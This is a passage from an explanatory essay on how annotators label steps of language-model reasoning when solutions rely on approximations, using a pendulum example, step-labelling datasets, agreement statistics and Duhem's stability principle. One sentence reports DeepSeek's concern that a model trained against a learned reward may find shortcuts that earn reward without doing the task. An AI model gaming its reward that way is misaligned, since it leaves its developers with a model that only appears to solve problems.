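# What counts as a wrong step when scientific reasoning relies on approximation and heuristics

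## What is a step label, and why is it hard to give one to an approximation?

A step label is a verdict on one part of a written solution, usually "correct" or "incorrect". Teachers have long marked homework in a similar way. The term comes from research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models often write out their working before they answer a hard question, and people, or increasingly other models, label each step. Developers use the labels to compare models and to train new ones.

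Step labelling developed around mathematics problems, where a false line is a mistake and the labeller's job is to find it. In the sciences, a physicist may leave out friction, treat a small angle as equal to its sine, or estimate a quantity as "about a thousand". The resulting lines are not strictly true, but many are good science. Some are blunders, and a labeller often can't tell which from the line alone.

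### Where a step begins and ends

A model writes its reasoning as one long text, and someone has to divide it into steps, usually at line breaks. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained the model that wrote their solutions to put each step on a new line. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which proposes having several models check a piece of reasoning together, the vast majority of work in the field starts a new step at every blank line.

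*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) points out that where a model breaks its lines depends on the examples its developers tuned it on, so splitting at line breaks may make a step a single equation in one model's output and a whole paragraph in another's. A second model could split the text by meaning instead, but *Reasoning Jury* rejects this because such a model splits the same text differently from one try to the next and may change the wording. *TRACES* (2026), a method for stopping a model's reasoning early once it has its answer, also relies on line breaks, and the paper lists this as a limitation.

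Where a solution is divided into steps matters more for an approximation than for a line of algebra, because the approximation and its justification ("the swing is narrow, so...") may fall in different steps. A labeller who judges the approximation by itself then sees only a false statement.

### What the labels are for

The easiest way to grade a solution is to compare only its final answer with a reference. A reward that depends only on the final answer is called an outcome reward. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, connect much of the recent progress in mathematics and code to outcome rewards, since a computer can check answers in those fields. The Chinese company DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward its R1 model on reasoning problems. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), justifies this choice on the grounds that when another model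 assigns the reward, the model in training is more likely to find shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. Developers train it on labeled steps so that it can predict the labels of new steps. This requires a label for every step, whereas an outcome reward needs only one for the whole solution. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) gives an average of 7.1 steps per solution in one common test set and 13.4 in another.

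Step labels are useful because bad reasoning can still produce a right answer. Lightman and colleagues note that answer-checking wrongly marks such solutions as correct, and that a step label also shows where the error is. Some tasks also have no answer to check. Shao, Luo and Lu (2025) make this point in *DeepSeekMath-V2* about theorem proving, where the task is to produce the derivation itself. They trained a model to verify proofs and used its verdicts as the reward.

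One use of a PRM is to choose among solutions. Lightman and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem, selected the one the PRM scored highest, and checked its final answer. On 500 problems from MATH, a standard collection of hard mathematics questions, the selected answers were right 78.2% of the time, more often than those chosen by an outcome-trained model or by majority vote. The PRM's score for a whole solution was the product of its step scores, each read as the probability that the step is correct. Five steps at 0.95 give 0.77, but lowering one of them to 0.3 reduces the product to 0.24. So a PRM that gives low scores to approximations would tend to pass over a good physics solution that uses one, even if the other steps were sound.

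The same experiment offers some reassurance on that point. The team also tested the PRM, which was trained only on labels for mathematics, on 45 questions from the AP Physics exam taken by American high-school students. The solutions it picked were right on 86.7% of the questions, against 77.8% for the outcome-trained model. But the difference is only four questions, and physics exam questions usually state the approximations to use ("a frictionless surface"), so the solver seldom has to choose one.

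Developers also use step scores in training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes using reward models to steer a solution as a model writes it, filter model-written solutions for training data, and supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever scores well when a model practises.

Step labels also help with auditing, which means finding out what went wrong and where. *Reasoning Jury* numbers the steps so that a reviewing model can link an objection to a particular one. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that sound steps matter even when the answer is right if people use the working for teaching or debugging, or if a model acts on its intermediate results. Step scores can also change a ranking. *PhysElite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on olympiad-level physics and reported both an answer score and a process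 score. For the process score, three LLM judges (language models prompted to assess another model's solution) split each solution into key steps and gave each step 1, 0.5 or 0. Grok-4.2 had the most right answers, 33.7% against 28.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude had the better process score, 49.6 against 47.6. The judges did not require a derivation to match the reference, because physics problems often have several valid routes. They gave 0.5 to partly correct steps, but it is not obvious that a deliberate approximation should get that score, since it may be entirely the right step to take.

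DeepSeek tried process reward models, which rely on step labels, early in the development of R1 and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts the reasons. Two of them were that general reasoning doesn't divide neatly into small steps, and that a step partway through a solution is difficult to mark as right or wrong. Approximations make that second problem worse.

### Four kinds of inexact step

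In *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026) contrast physics with mathematics built on axioms and proof. They write that exact solutions are rare in physics and that progress often depends on well-justified approximations. Using approximations well means choosing a suitable one, stating its assumptions and knowing its regime of validity, the range of conditions in which it is accurate enough. They warn that language models may use the textbook approximation without checking that the problem allows it.

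The words for inexact steps overlap in ordinary use. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, separates two of them with a falling body. An approximation is an inexact description of the system under study. Suppose a body of unit mass falls from rest through thin air, with a small friction coefficient k. Its speed after time t is

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − ...

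where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Early in the fall the first term is nearly the whole of it, so v = gt is a good approximation. An idealization is a different, simpler system whose properties describe the real one inexactly. Here that system is the same body falling in a vacuum, where v = gt holds exactly. A labeller who finds "v = gt" in a solution may therefore be looking at a slightly false statement about a real body or a perfectly true one about an imaginary body, and solvers rarely say which they mean. (Philosophers have a good deal more to say about idealization, including whether reasoning can be sound when it starts from an assumption known to be false.)

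A heuristic is a rule that usually works in a field but isn't guaranteed to. For example, chemists say that a reaction goes about twice as fast for every 10 °C of warming, which is true of many reactions, but some behave very differently. An approximation often comes with a formula for its error. For v = gt, the terms left out of the series above give the error. A heuristic has no such formula, and it may fail without warning.

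An order-of-magnitude estimate is meant to be right only to within a factor of about ten. For example, at 70 beats a minute, about half a million minutes a year and 80 years, a human heart beats roughly three billion times in a lifetime. Someone whose heart beats two billion times doesn't refute this estimate, but if we graded it as an exact count, it would be wrong for practically everyone.

### A pendulum and two questions

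Take a pendulum 1.00 m long that starts from rest at 20 degrees to the vertical. Its bob is small and heavy, so the air slows it only slightly over a couple of minutes. A model writes this solution, with g = 9.80 m/s²:

1. Ignore air resistance.
2. Replace sin θ by θ in the equation of motion, where θ is the angle from the vertical.
3. The period is then T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length.
4. For L = 1.00 m this gives T = 2.007 s.
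5. After 65 such periods, or 130.5 s, the bob is back at its release point.

The force that pulls the bob back towards the middle is proportional to sin θ, which gives an equation with no solution in elementary functions. Step 2 replaces sin θ with θ, which makes the equation easy to solve, and the formula in step 3 follows exactly from this simpler equation.

Suppose two people ask different questions about this pendulum. Question A is what its period is, to within 1%. Question B is where the bob is after 130.5 s. The first four steps answer A, and B needs all five. Step 2 leads to a period within the 1% allowed, so it is good enough for A. But the small error in that period adds up over 65 periods, so the position in step 5 is badly off and step 2 is not good enough for B.

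The two questions differ in their target quantity, which is the quantity the problem asks for, and in how an error in the period affects it. Question A also states a tolerance, or how far an answer may be off and still count as right, while question B, like many problems, does not. Norton declines to fix a general standard for how inexact an approximation may be. He writes that a 10% error can be a good approximation in one context and "an egregious mismatch" in another, and he assumes only that each target system has some standard, perhaps a vague one. That is enough for his purposes but not quite enough for a labeller, because A and B concern the same swing of the same pendulum and still call for opposite verdicts on step 2. His remark about idealizations is closer to what a labeller needs. He says a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if the question is how it stacks, but not if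 the question is how it floats.

### Three things "wrong" can mean

Someone who calls a step wrong may mean that it is false, that it does not follow from the steps before it, or that it makes the final answer wrong.

Versions of all three meanings are in use. Lee and Hockenmaier found the criteria for judging steps "highly unstandardized" and sorted them into four groups: groundedness, validity, utility and coherence. A step is grounded if it is true according to the information in the problem, valid if it is free of error as an inference, and useful if it helps to reach the correct answer. These three correspond fairly well to the three meanings, except that groundedness measures truth against the problem as set. If the question had said "neglect air resistance", step 1 would be grounded even though the air would still be there. A step is coherent if earlier steps have supplied what it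 needs, so a step that uses an unexplained number would fail.

In exact mathematics the three meanings usually go together. If the premises are true and every step follows, then every line is true and so is the answer. A false line means that some step didn't follow, and it usually makes the answer wrong. Exceptions are common on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a finding from ProcessBench, a test of how well models locate errors, that 51.8% of the solutions that reached the right answer on olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection contained a faulty step. The label is still clear in these cases. The solver guessed or two errors cancelled out, and a mathematician who finds the bad step will call it bad whatever the answer was.

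The small-angle step is different. Its success on question A is predictable, since anyone can work out the size of the error in advance. Whether the step counts as wrong depends on which of the three meanings we use.

The equation sin θ = θ is false at every angle except zero. *Measuring AI Reasoning* recommends using explicit, mechanical checks of validity wherever possible, such as verifying the arithmetic, rather than judging what looks plausible. Step 4 would pass such a check, but step 2 would fail in the same way for both A and B if the checker read it as an equation.

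Whether step 2 follows from what precedes it depends on how strict the test is. Lee and Hockenmaier report two versions in the literature. The strict version requires the earlier steps to entail the new one, and step 2 fails because nothing in step 1 entails that a sine equals its angle. The loose version requires only that the new step not contradict the earlier ones, so step 2 passes. Steps 3, 4 and 5 pass both versions, rounding aside, because they follow from the inexact assumption in step 2. Step 3 is therefore a valid inference, but it is slightly false as a claim about the real pendulum.

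Only the third meaning separates A from B, and it does so by looking beyond the step to the question.

The disagreement has practical effects because many labelling projects, including that of Lightman and colleagues, use first-error labelling, which marks only the earliest wrong step and leaves later steps unjudged. Three careful labellers could label the solution to question B differently. One marks step 1 because there is air in the room. Another uses the loose test of inference, finds every line consistent with the lines above it, and marks nothing, although the final answer is wrong. The third marks step 2, where the answer went wrong, but would not mark that step in the solution to question A, even though the first four lines are the same.

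## What are annotators told to mark as wrong, and how far do they agree?

The three labellers in the pendulum example disagreed because nobody had told them which kind of wrongness to look for. Several research groups have published the written instructions they give real annotators, so we can apply those to the pendulum. This is a little unfair, since most of the groups were thinking only of mathematics. But a PRM trained on mathematics labels may well be used to score physics, as in the AP Physics test described above, and its scores will then reflect its annotators' standards.

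### Five sets of instructions

Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, the best-known collection of human step labels, which has about 800,000 labels on MATH solutions. Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be appropriate, reasonable and correct, and to contain "only computations that can be verified easily". A positive step also had to make progress toward the solution. Labellers marked every other step negative.

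OpenAI released the full labelling instructions with the data. In them, the three labels are Great, Okay and Bad, and a step counts as easy to verify if a labeller can check it in about thirty seconds or less. The labeller may use a calculator or look up a theorem if a quick search turns it up. But a labeller who feels the need for pencil and paper should mark the step Bad, because the solver didn't explain it well enough. So a negative label in PRM800K doesn't always mean that the step is false. A true statement that skips too much gets the same label as a wrong sum, and the label gives a PRM no way to distinguish them.

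Lightman and colleagues describe the neutral label in two ways that don't quite match. In the body of their paper, it is a label for ambiguity, to use when a step is "subtly misleading" or is valid but a poor idea. In the appendix and the instructions, a neutral step is a correct one that makes no progress, such as a restatement of the problem. The small-angle step would be a natural candidate for the label under the first description. Under the second, a labeller would first have to decide that the step is correct, which is what is in doubt.

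In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first "major mistake" in solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A step counted as a major mistake if "the information expressed is incorrect", or if the solver could no longer reach the correct solution without undoing it. These are quite different tests, because a step can be false without preventing a correct solution.

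*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test set of 3,400 solutions, most of them to competition and olympiad problems. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the earliest error in each solution. Their instructions list mathematical, logical, conceptual and completeness errors. Two of these categories bear on approximations, because logical errors include "unwarranted assumptions" and completeness errors include missing justifications that affect whether the solution is valid. The idea of an unwarranted assumption suits physics better than that of a false statement, because it implies that some assumptions are warranted. But the team let the annotators decide which, and encouraged them to go beyond the list and use their own expertise.

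*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has the strictest instructions. Its annotators checked proofs that three leading models wrote for recent olympiad problems. Every conclusion in a step had to be deducible from earlier correct steps. If a step relied on a theorem, the annotator had to confirm that the theorem's conditions held. If the solver wrote that a second case "follows by a similar argument", which the team calls hand-waving, the annotator had to check that it did. Annotators were told to record any error, "no matter how minor".

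When a step skips part of its argument, *Hard2Verify* annotators do the missing work and pass the step if the argument holds, whereas PRM800K labellers should mark it Bad. Time probably explains much of this difference. Pandit and colleagues report that grading one solution took 90 minutes on average and each review another 63, which is too long to spend on each of the 75,000 solutions in PRM800K.

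*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the fifth set, covers science. It had annotators find and classify the first error in 3,595 solutions to problems in physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and several kinds of logical reasoning. A knowledge-based error uses incorrect outside knowledge, a factual error contradicts what the problem states, a computational error is a miscalculation, and a logical error is a conclusion that the available information doesn't support. Anything else goes under "others". The list has no entry for a bad approximation, and the paper gives no rule for recognising a good one, although nearly 400 of the solutions are in physics.

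### What happens after the first error

The projects also treat the steps after a mistake differently. Zheng and colleagues asked only for the earliest error, because a later step can apply valid rules to a wrong number, which makes its correctness debatable. Sun and colleagues did the same, and Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling a solution at its first negative step. Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first major mistake, then automatically labelled every later step "incorrect", because their label records whether the solution is correct *so far*.

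Annotators for *Hard2Verify* judged every step by hand and had to mark a step wrong if it relied on an earlier error. In the example they received, step 1 states that 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8. Both count as wrong, although the addition in step 2 is correct. Many schoolteachers instead give credit for a correct calculation on a wrong number, a practice known as "error carried forward". Pandit and colleagues rejected it because a competition proof earns full marks only if all of it is correct. Annotators labelled 780 of the 1,860 steps "incorrect", and some of those are presumably valid inferences from an earlier error.

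As a result, a dispute over one approximation can change several labels. Suppose an annotator decides that the small-angle step is an error in the four-line solution to question A, about the period. Under first-error labelling, the solution gets one "incorrect" label. Under the rule for *Hard2Verify*, steps 3 and 4 also fail, so three of the four lines in a textbook answer are marked wrong. If the annotator accepts the step, all four lines can pass under either system.

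### The pendulum under each set of rules

Step 2 of the pendulum solution reads "replace sin θ by θ in the equation of motion". Question A asks for the period to within 1%, and question B asks where the bob is after 130.5 seconds. The table gives the verdict on step 2 that seems most natural under each set of instructions.

| Instructions | Question A (step is good enough) | Question B (step is not good enough) |
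|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues, PRM800K | Unclear: depends on how the labeller reads and checks it | Wrong, unless the labeller blames step 5 instead |
| Uesato and colleagues | Wrong if read as a false statement; otherwise fine | Wrong: the solver would have to undo it |
| Zheng and colleagues, *ProcessBench* | Fine if the annotator finds the assumption warranted | Wrong: unwarranted assumption |
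| Pandit and colleagues, *Hard2Verify* | Wrong: does not follow from earlier steps | Wrong, and so are steps 3 to 5 |
| Sun and colleagues, *LSR-Ben* | No error type clearly fits | Probably a logical error, at step 2 or step 5 |

Under every set of instructions, an annotator would mark some step in question B as wrong, though not always the same step. The verdicts differ on question A, where the step is good physics. On this one example, then, the rules work better for catching a bad approximation than for clearing a good one, and the likely error is to label a sound step as wrong.

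A careful labeller could raise one by using PRM800K's thirty-second check. An angle of 20 degrees is 0.349 radians, and a calculator gives its sine as 0.342. Replacing the sine with the angle therefore gives a value about 2% too large, and the question allows only 1%, so the step seems to fail. But that 2% is the error in the force at the release point, where it is greatest. The bob spends the rest of its swing at smaller angles, and the period comes out less than 1% off. To see this, the labeller must either work through some calculus, which needs pencil and paper and makes the step Bad, or look up the correction, which is easy to find in a quick search and may make the step Great. The label then depends mostly on the labeller's habits.

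The solver's wording can also change which step is marked as the first error. In one worked example in OpenAI's instructions, a solver working on x² + x = 0 writes that if x is not 0, we can divide by x to get x + 1 = 0, and then answers x = −1. The division is good, or at worst okay, because it states nothing wrong. The final answer is bad because the solver has forgotten the case x = 0. If the pendulum solution had said "if the angle is small, sin θ is close to θ", that step would have stated nothing wrong either. The physics would be the same, but by analogy a labeller on question B should then pass step 2 and mark the first error at step 5, where the solver relied on the formula without asking whether the angle was small enough.

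Under the rule of Uesato and colleagues, the verdict depends on what the step expresses. "Replace sin θ by θ" is an instruction to oneself and arguably expresses no information, but an annotator who reads it as the claim that the two are equal must mark it as wrong. The other half of the rule works well here, because after step 2 it is still possible to reach the right answer to question A but not to question B. Of the five wordings, it is the only one that explicitly directs the annotator's attention to the question. However, an annotator may stop after applying the half about truth.

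### What annotators see besides the solution

Annotators usually have the correct answer or a reference solution when they judge a solution. Lightman and colleagues gave annotators the correct final answer but withheld the reference solution to avoid biasing them towards one approach. Zheng and colleagues found that even doctoral students in mathematics hesitated when they weren't sure how to approach a problem, which slowed them down and made their labels worse, so the team gave them reference solutions. Uesato and colleagues also supplied reference solutions, as did Pandit and colleagues, who reminded annotators that other approaches may be valid.

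In physics, a reference solution would not only help annotators with hard problems but also give them a tolerance for approximation, which the written rules leave out. An annotator will probably pass step 2 of the pendulum solution if the reference uses the small-angle formula, but the same step looks like a shortcut if the reference gives the exact period.

Knowing the correct answer can also affect which step labellers mark as wrong. For most of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues chose convincing solutions with wrong answers, since those are the most useful for training a PRM. Only 13.2% of the solutions in this main phase reached the correct answer, so labellers were usually looking for a mistake they knew existed. That is a reasonable way to find a slip in algebra. But in a physics solution with several approximations and one misplaced factor of two, it could easily lead a labeller to mark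 the first line that isn't strictly true, which may be harmless.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

With rules this open, we should expect annotators to disagree, and several projects have measured how often they do. The share of steps that two annotators label the same way is a misleading measure of agreement when most steps are correct.

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 steps, each marks 8 as wrong, and their labels match on 90. Then both mark the same 3 steps as wrong, each marks 5 that the other accepts, and neither marks the remaining 87. So despite 90% agreement overall, they agree on only 3 of the 13 steps that at least one of them marked as wrong.

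Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how often the two would have matched if each had scattered their 8 objections at random. Both would accept a given step with probability 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.846, and both would reject it with probability 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.006. Chance alone would give agreement of 0.853. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the annotators actually fill:

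κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If each annotator had marked 50 of the 100 steps as wrong and they had still matched on 90, kappa would be 0.8. So for the same raw agreement, kappa is lower when errors are rare. This seems fair for step labels, since people collect them to find errors, though some people consider it a flaw. Krippendorff's alpha, which some of the projects below use, also corrects for chance agreement and works with more than two annotators.

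The example is close to real data. Uesato and colleagues tested ten models on 200 problems each, using only solutions with correct final answers, and had two raters look for mistakes in the working. For one model, both raters found a mistake in 4.8% of the solutions, and at least one did in 18.0%. If the two raters found mistakes equally often, kappa is about 0.35. The same calculation gives 0.44 for the model with the best agreement. For another model, at least one rater found a mistake in 6.8% of the solutions, but the two never marked the same solution, so kappa is slightly below zero.

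These were grade-school problems with a written definition of a major mistake. But a mistake that leaves the final answer intact is often sloppy phrasing, and it's hard to agree on how much sloppiness to allow. The paper's example is a solution that says "there are 2 days in a day" but still reaches the right number.

To screen labellers for PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues wrote 30 questions, noted which steps a labeller could reasonably mark as incorrect, and admitted people who matched the researchers' verdicts at least 75% of the time. They mixed more test questions into the later work and removed labellers whose quality declined. These checks kept labellers close to one standard and measured how well they had learned it, but didn't measure how often two trained labellers would agree on a difficult step.

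### Agreement on harder problems and in the sciences

In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) collected labels for REVEAL, a dataset that covers general knowledge and reasoning more than mathematics. A quarter of its questions ask for rough numerical estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Five people labelled each step. They distinguished steps that bring in a fact from steps that draw an inference, and compared the factual steps with passages from Wikipedia. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the factual steps and 0.46 for the inferences. 18% of the answers contained at least one step on which no three of the five annotators agreed.

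That agreement is modest for a project that split the work into two simpler tasks, ran three pilot rounds and made annotators justify every label. The questionnaire's wording may have lowered it. In the paper, an inference is correct if it "can be logically inferred from the previous steps", but the questionnaire asked whether the inference was "consistent with the previous steps", which is a looser test. Annotators who read the question differently could give the small-angle step opposite labels in good faith.

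In *ProcessBench*, three experts initially checked each solution, and they counted as agreeing only if all three named the same first error or all three found none. The table gives the share of solutions in the final dataset on which these first three experts agreed, as problems get harder.

| Problems | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
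| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Agreement falls steadily with difficulty in both columns. The gap between the columns is partly due to the task itself, because annotators can mark a solution as sound in only one way but may have eight or nine places to put an error. Two experts who spot the same flaw count as disagreeing if one marks the line where it enters and the other marks a later line that it makes wrong. The disagreement is still notable because the annotators have doctoral-level training and a reference solution, and are working in the one subject where a false line is supposed to be plainly false.

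*LSR-Ben* is the only one of these datasets with separate figures for the sciences. All three annotators gave the same result for 87.2% of the physics solutions, 82.4% in chemistry, 81.0% in computer science and 76.2% in biology. The physics figure is surprisingly high if we expect approximations to cause disagreement. But Sun and colleagues counted agreement only after a round in which annotators could reconsider. When the three differed, each saw the others' verdicts and reasons and could either change their own verdict or write a rebuttal, and a second round followed if they still differed. These figures therefore can't be compared with the first-round figures for *ProcessBench*.

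The physics questions also left more room for approximation than open problems would, because they come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. A solver using a small-angle formula only needs a result closer to the right option than to any other, so the spacing of the options acts as an unstated tolerance. Annotators were still unanimous less often on faulty physics solutions (79.9%) than on sound ones (93.4%).

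Agreement may be low in biology because of the kinds of errors its solutions contain. Annotators attributed 43.5% of the faulty biology solutions to mistakes in outside knowledge, compared with 19.6% in physics, and put another 19.9% of the faulty biology solutions under "others". Perhaps people find it harder to agree on what is known in a field than on what follows from a formula. Chemistry doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because nearly half of its errors were miscalculations and agreement was still lower than in physics.

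### What happens to the disputed cases

Most projects discard solutions on which annotators can't agree. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and a fifth expert when the first three differed, and discarded the solution if no three of the five gave the same answer. This removed about 30% of solutions, which the percentages in the table above exclude. The first three experts all agreed on about 66% of solutions in the final dataset, but on only roughly 46% when the discarded solutions are included.

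Sun and colleagues discarded about 15% of their data after the two rounds of persuasion. Uesato and colleagues removed about 20% of theirs by dropping annotators who often disagreed with others and problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous.

There are good reasons to discard cases where annotators disagree, since a test set needs a right answer to compare with and a careless annotator adds only noise. But the discarded cases aren't a random sample. An approximation that one expert accepts and another rejects produces a split vote, so a cleaned dataset will tend to contain the clear blunders and the uncontroversial simplifications and to lack the steps in between. A PRM can then score well on the test without anyone learning how it treats those doubtful steps. Removing annotators for low agreement has a similar effect. It excludes careless annotators, but it would also exclude a lone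 physicist who kept passing steps that the mathematicians on the team failed.

Zheng and colleagues and Sun and colleagues also discarded solutions that reached a wrong answer although the annotators found no wrong step. In mathematics this looks like an oversight by the annotators, and it made up less than 1% of cases for *ProcessBench*. In physics it can happen without any oversight. The solution to question B is an example, if the annotators use the loose test of inference and pass every line. This rule would then exclude from the dataset the solution that best shows how an approximation fails.

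REVEAL is an exception. Jacovi and colleagues put the answers containing steps on which annotators disagreed into a separate collection, and published all five labels for each step with the annotators' reasons. But they left this collection out of their model tests because it has no agreed verdicts to test against.

### Teachers and mathematicians

The trouble may predate the labelling of machine output, since some of the instructions are close to those teachers have long used to mark students' working. The manual for *MR-GSM8K* (2023), another dataset of grade-school solutions, tells annotators to look for the first wrong step even when the final answer is right. In *MathEDU* (2025), three experts in mathematics education marked the faulty steps in students' work and sorted the errors into wrong operations or concepts, calculation errors and incomplete answers. They could also flag errors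 that fitted none of these categories. As with *LSR-Ben*, the scheme has no obvious place for a deliberate simplification.

Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2004), in *Grading Student Problem Solutions*, asked physics instructors to score the same student solutions and explain their reasons as they did so. The instructors wanted to see the student's reasoning, but they were also reluctant to deduct marks from a solution that might be right, and they tended to read correct thinking into a solution that left out most of its reasoning. These preferences conflict when a student writes very little. Some instructors then put the burden of proof on the student, who had to show understanding to earn the marks, while others put it on themselves and deducted marks only for a visible mistake. PRM800K and *Hard2Verify* differ in a similar way, but here each instructor chose an approach without being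 told which to use.

Professional mathematicians don't share a single standard either. Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof (*On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, 2013). They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Most of those who accepted it kept their verdict after the researchers showed them an objection that others had raised.

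### Why annotators disagree

That last result suggests that we can sort disagreements by telling annotators what the others saw and checking whether they change their minds. Disagreements caused by slips should disappear at once, since someone who missed a sign error will usually admit it when a colleague points to the line. Slips are surely common, because checking is tedious. Jacovi and colleagues examined 52 disputed inferences in REVEAL and found that 22 involved a calculation or change of units that was hard to verify. More time, a calculator, a second look or an exchange of reasons like the one in *LSR-Ben* would settle most of these.

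Some disagreements between annotators are mainly about how a solution is divided into steps. Zheng and colleagues found that some models broke their solutions into fragments and others wrote long paragraphs, and they worried that this would keep annotators from applying a common standard. They had a language model re-divide every solution into logically complete steps before anyone labelled it, and Sun and colleagues did the same. Re-dividing helps annotators judge an approximation if it puts the approximation and its justification in the same step, but it can't help if the solver gave no justification.

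An unstated justification is harder to judge, because annotators may agree on every fact and still disagree about how much the solver needed to explain. In REVEAL, the most frequent complication among the disputed factual steps was general knowledge that some annotators applied and others did not. Jacovi and colleagues found it in 51 of the 199 steps. A physicist who reads "replace sin θ by θ" fills in "because the swing is narrow" without noticing, while a mathematician may notice only that the reason is missing. Instructions can settle this by setting a rule, as those for PRM800K and *Hard2Verify* do in opposite ways, and annotators who know the rule should then agree.

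Annotators may also have different purposes in mind. One of the disputed steps in REVEAL states that there are "around 7.5e+9 people in the world", and the Wikipedia passage gives 7.55 billion. The step is hedged and off by less than 1%. Whether the passage fully supports it depends on what the number is for, and the annotators had no instructions about that. Jacovi and colleagues tagged 3 disputed factual steps with this kind of problem, 26 in which the step gave an approximate figure without enough hedging, and 20 in which it picked one value out of a range. A step could have several tags, so approximation played a part in at most a quarter of the 199 disputed steps.

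That is the most direct evidence in these datasets on how people label approximations, but the tags cover only the steps that annotators disputed. We would also need to know how many approximate steps they labelled without dispute, and whether those labels were right for the question at hand. The figures for *LSR-Ben* don't show this. They are grouped by subject and by whether the solution contains an error, so a physics solution that sets up an exact equation counts the same as one that neglects half the forces.

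Extra training would do little to resolve disagreements about what an approximation is for. Two annotators can both know that the small-angle formula gives a pendulum's period with an error of less than 1%, but one may rightly accept it for a rough measurement while the other rightly rejects it for a clock.

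## When does an approximation make a step wrong?

The annotator who accepts the small-angle formula for a rough measurement and the one who rejects it for a clock are following the same rule, which is to accept the step if the quantity they care about comes out close enough. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued for a rule of this kind in a chapter of *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). According to Fletcher's *The Principle of Stability* (2020), philosophers have rarely discussed that chapter.

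### Duhem's requirement

A mathematician only has to prove that if one statement is exactly true, another is too. Duhem thought this was no use to a physicist, whose premises come from measurements and are never exactly true. The physicist must also prove that "the second proposition remains approximately exact when the first is only approximately true", and should work out how large an error in the conclusion a given error in the premises can cause.

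Duhem's example is a formula for the melting point of ice under pressure. Suppose a gauge reads 10 atmospheres, and the true pressure could be anything from 9.95 to 10.05. The melting point falls by only about 0.0075 °C per atmosphere, so the formula's results across this range differ by less than a thousandth of a degree. The deduction is useful because that is too small a difference to show on a thermometer that reads to a hundredth. With a crude gauge that leaves the pressure uncertain by 10 atmospheres, the results would spread over 0.075 °C, and the formula would no longer predict what the thermometer reads. Duhem accepted that a deduction could therefore be useful in one laboratory and useless in another.

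Fletcher generalizes the requirement. When we infer that a real system has some property because a model has it, the inference is justified only if all sufficiently similar models have the property too. Fletcher calls such a property stable. Duhem was mainly worried about measurement error, but the principle also covers deliberate simplifications, so we can treat "sin θ = θ" as another nearly true premise.

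Some properties aren't stable under small changes. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard studied a particle that slides without friction on a surface shaped like a bull's head, with horns and ears that stretch to infinity. If we know exactly how the particle starts, we can work out whether it circles a horn forever or eventually runs off along one. But arbitrarily small changes in the start can change the answer, so no measurement could be precise enough to settle it. Duhem feared that the same might be true of whether the planets will stay in orbit forever.

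Whether an approximation makes a step wrong also depends on what counts as similar. In Fletcher's example, two bodies fall with slightly different starting speeds. We can keep them as close together as we like over any fixed time by making those speeds close enough, but with unlimited time they drift arbitrarily far apart.

Question B, about the bob's position after 130.5 seconds, is a similar case, except that the position is stable in Fletcher's sense. The time is finite, and for a small enough swing the small-angle formula would still predict the position well after 65 periods. If the bob were released at 6 degrees, for example, it would be back within about a quarter of a degree of its release point. The solution goes wrong only because 20 degrees is too wide. Stability means only that some range of similar models agrees, so a labeller also needs numbers to tell whether the model in the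 solution is close enough to the real pendulum. This is not an objection to the principle, which Fletcher presents only as a necessary condition for a justified inference.

The principle does help decide whether the error in question B belongs to step 2 or step 5, which the annotators' instructions left open. It limits what we may infer from a model, but doesn't imply that the model is wrong. Duhem doubted that astronomers could determine the planets' distant future, but not that Newton's mechanics describes planets. Similarly, the simplified pendulum in step 2 is a good model of the period, but the solver isn't justified in using it at step 5 to infer a position after 65 periods. A labeller might still prefer to mark step 2, because the solver would have to go back there to repair the solution.

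Scientists sometimes add an assumption to make a conclusion stable. Geophysicists use earthquake waves to work out the density of the Earth's interior, but many density patterns fit the same data, and a tiny change in the data can change the inferred density enormously. So they restrict the search to patterns that don't vary wildly over short distances. A labeller could easily mark that restriction as an "unwarranted assumption", one of the error types in *ProcessBench*, even though the data wouldn't support a definite conclusion without it.

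### How much a small error grows

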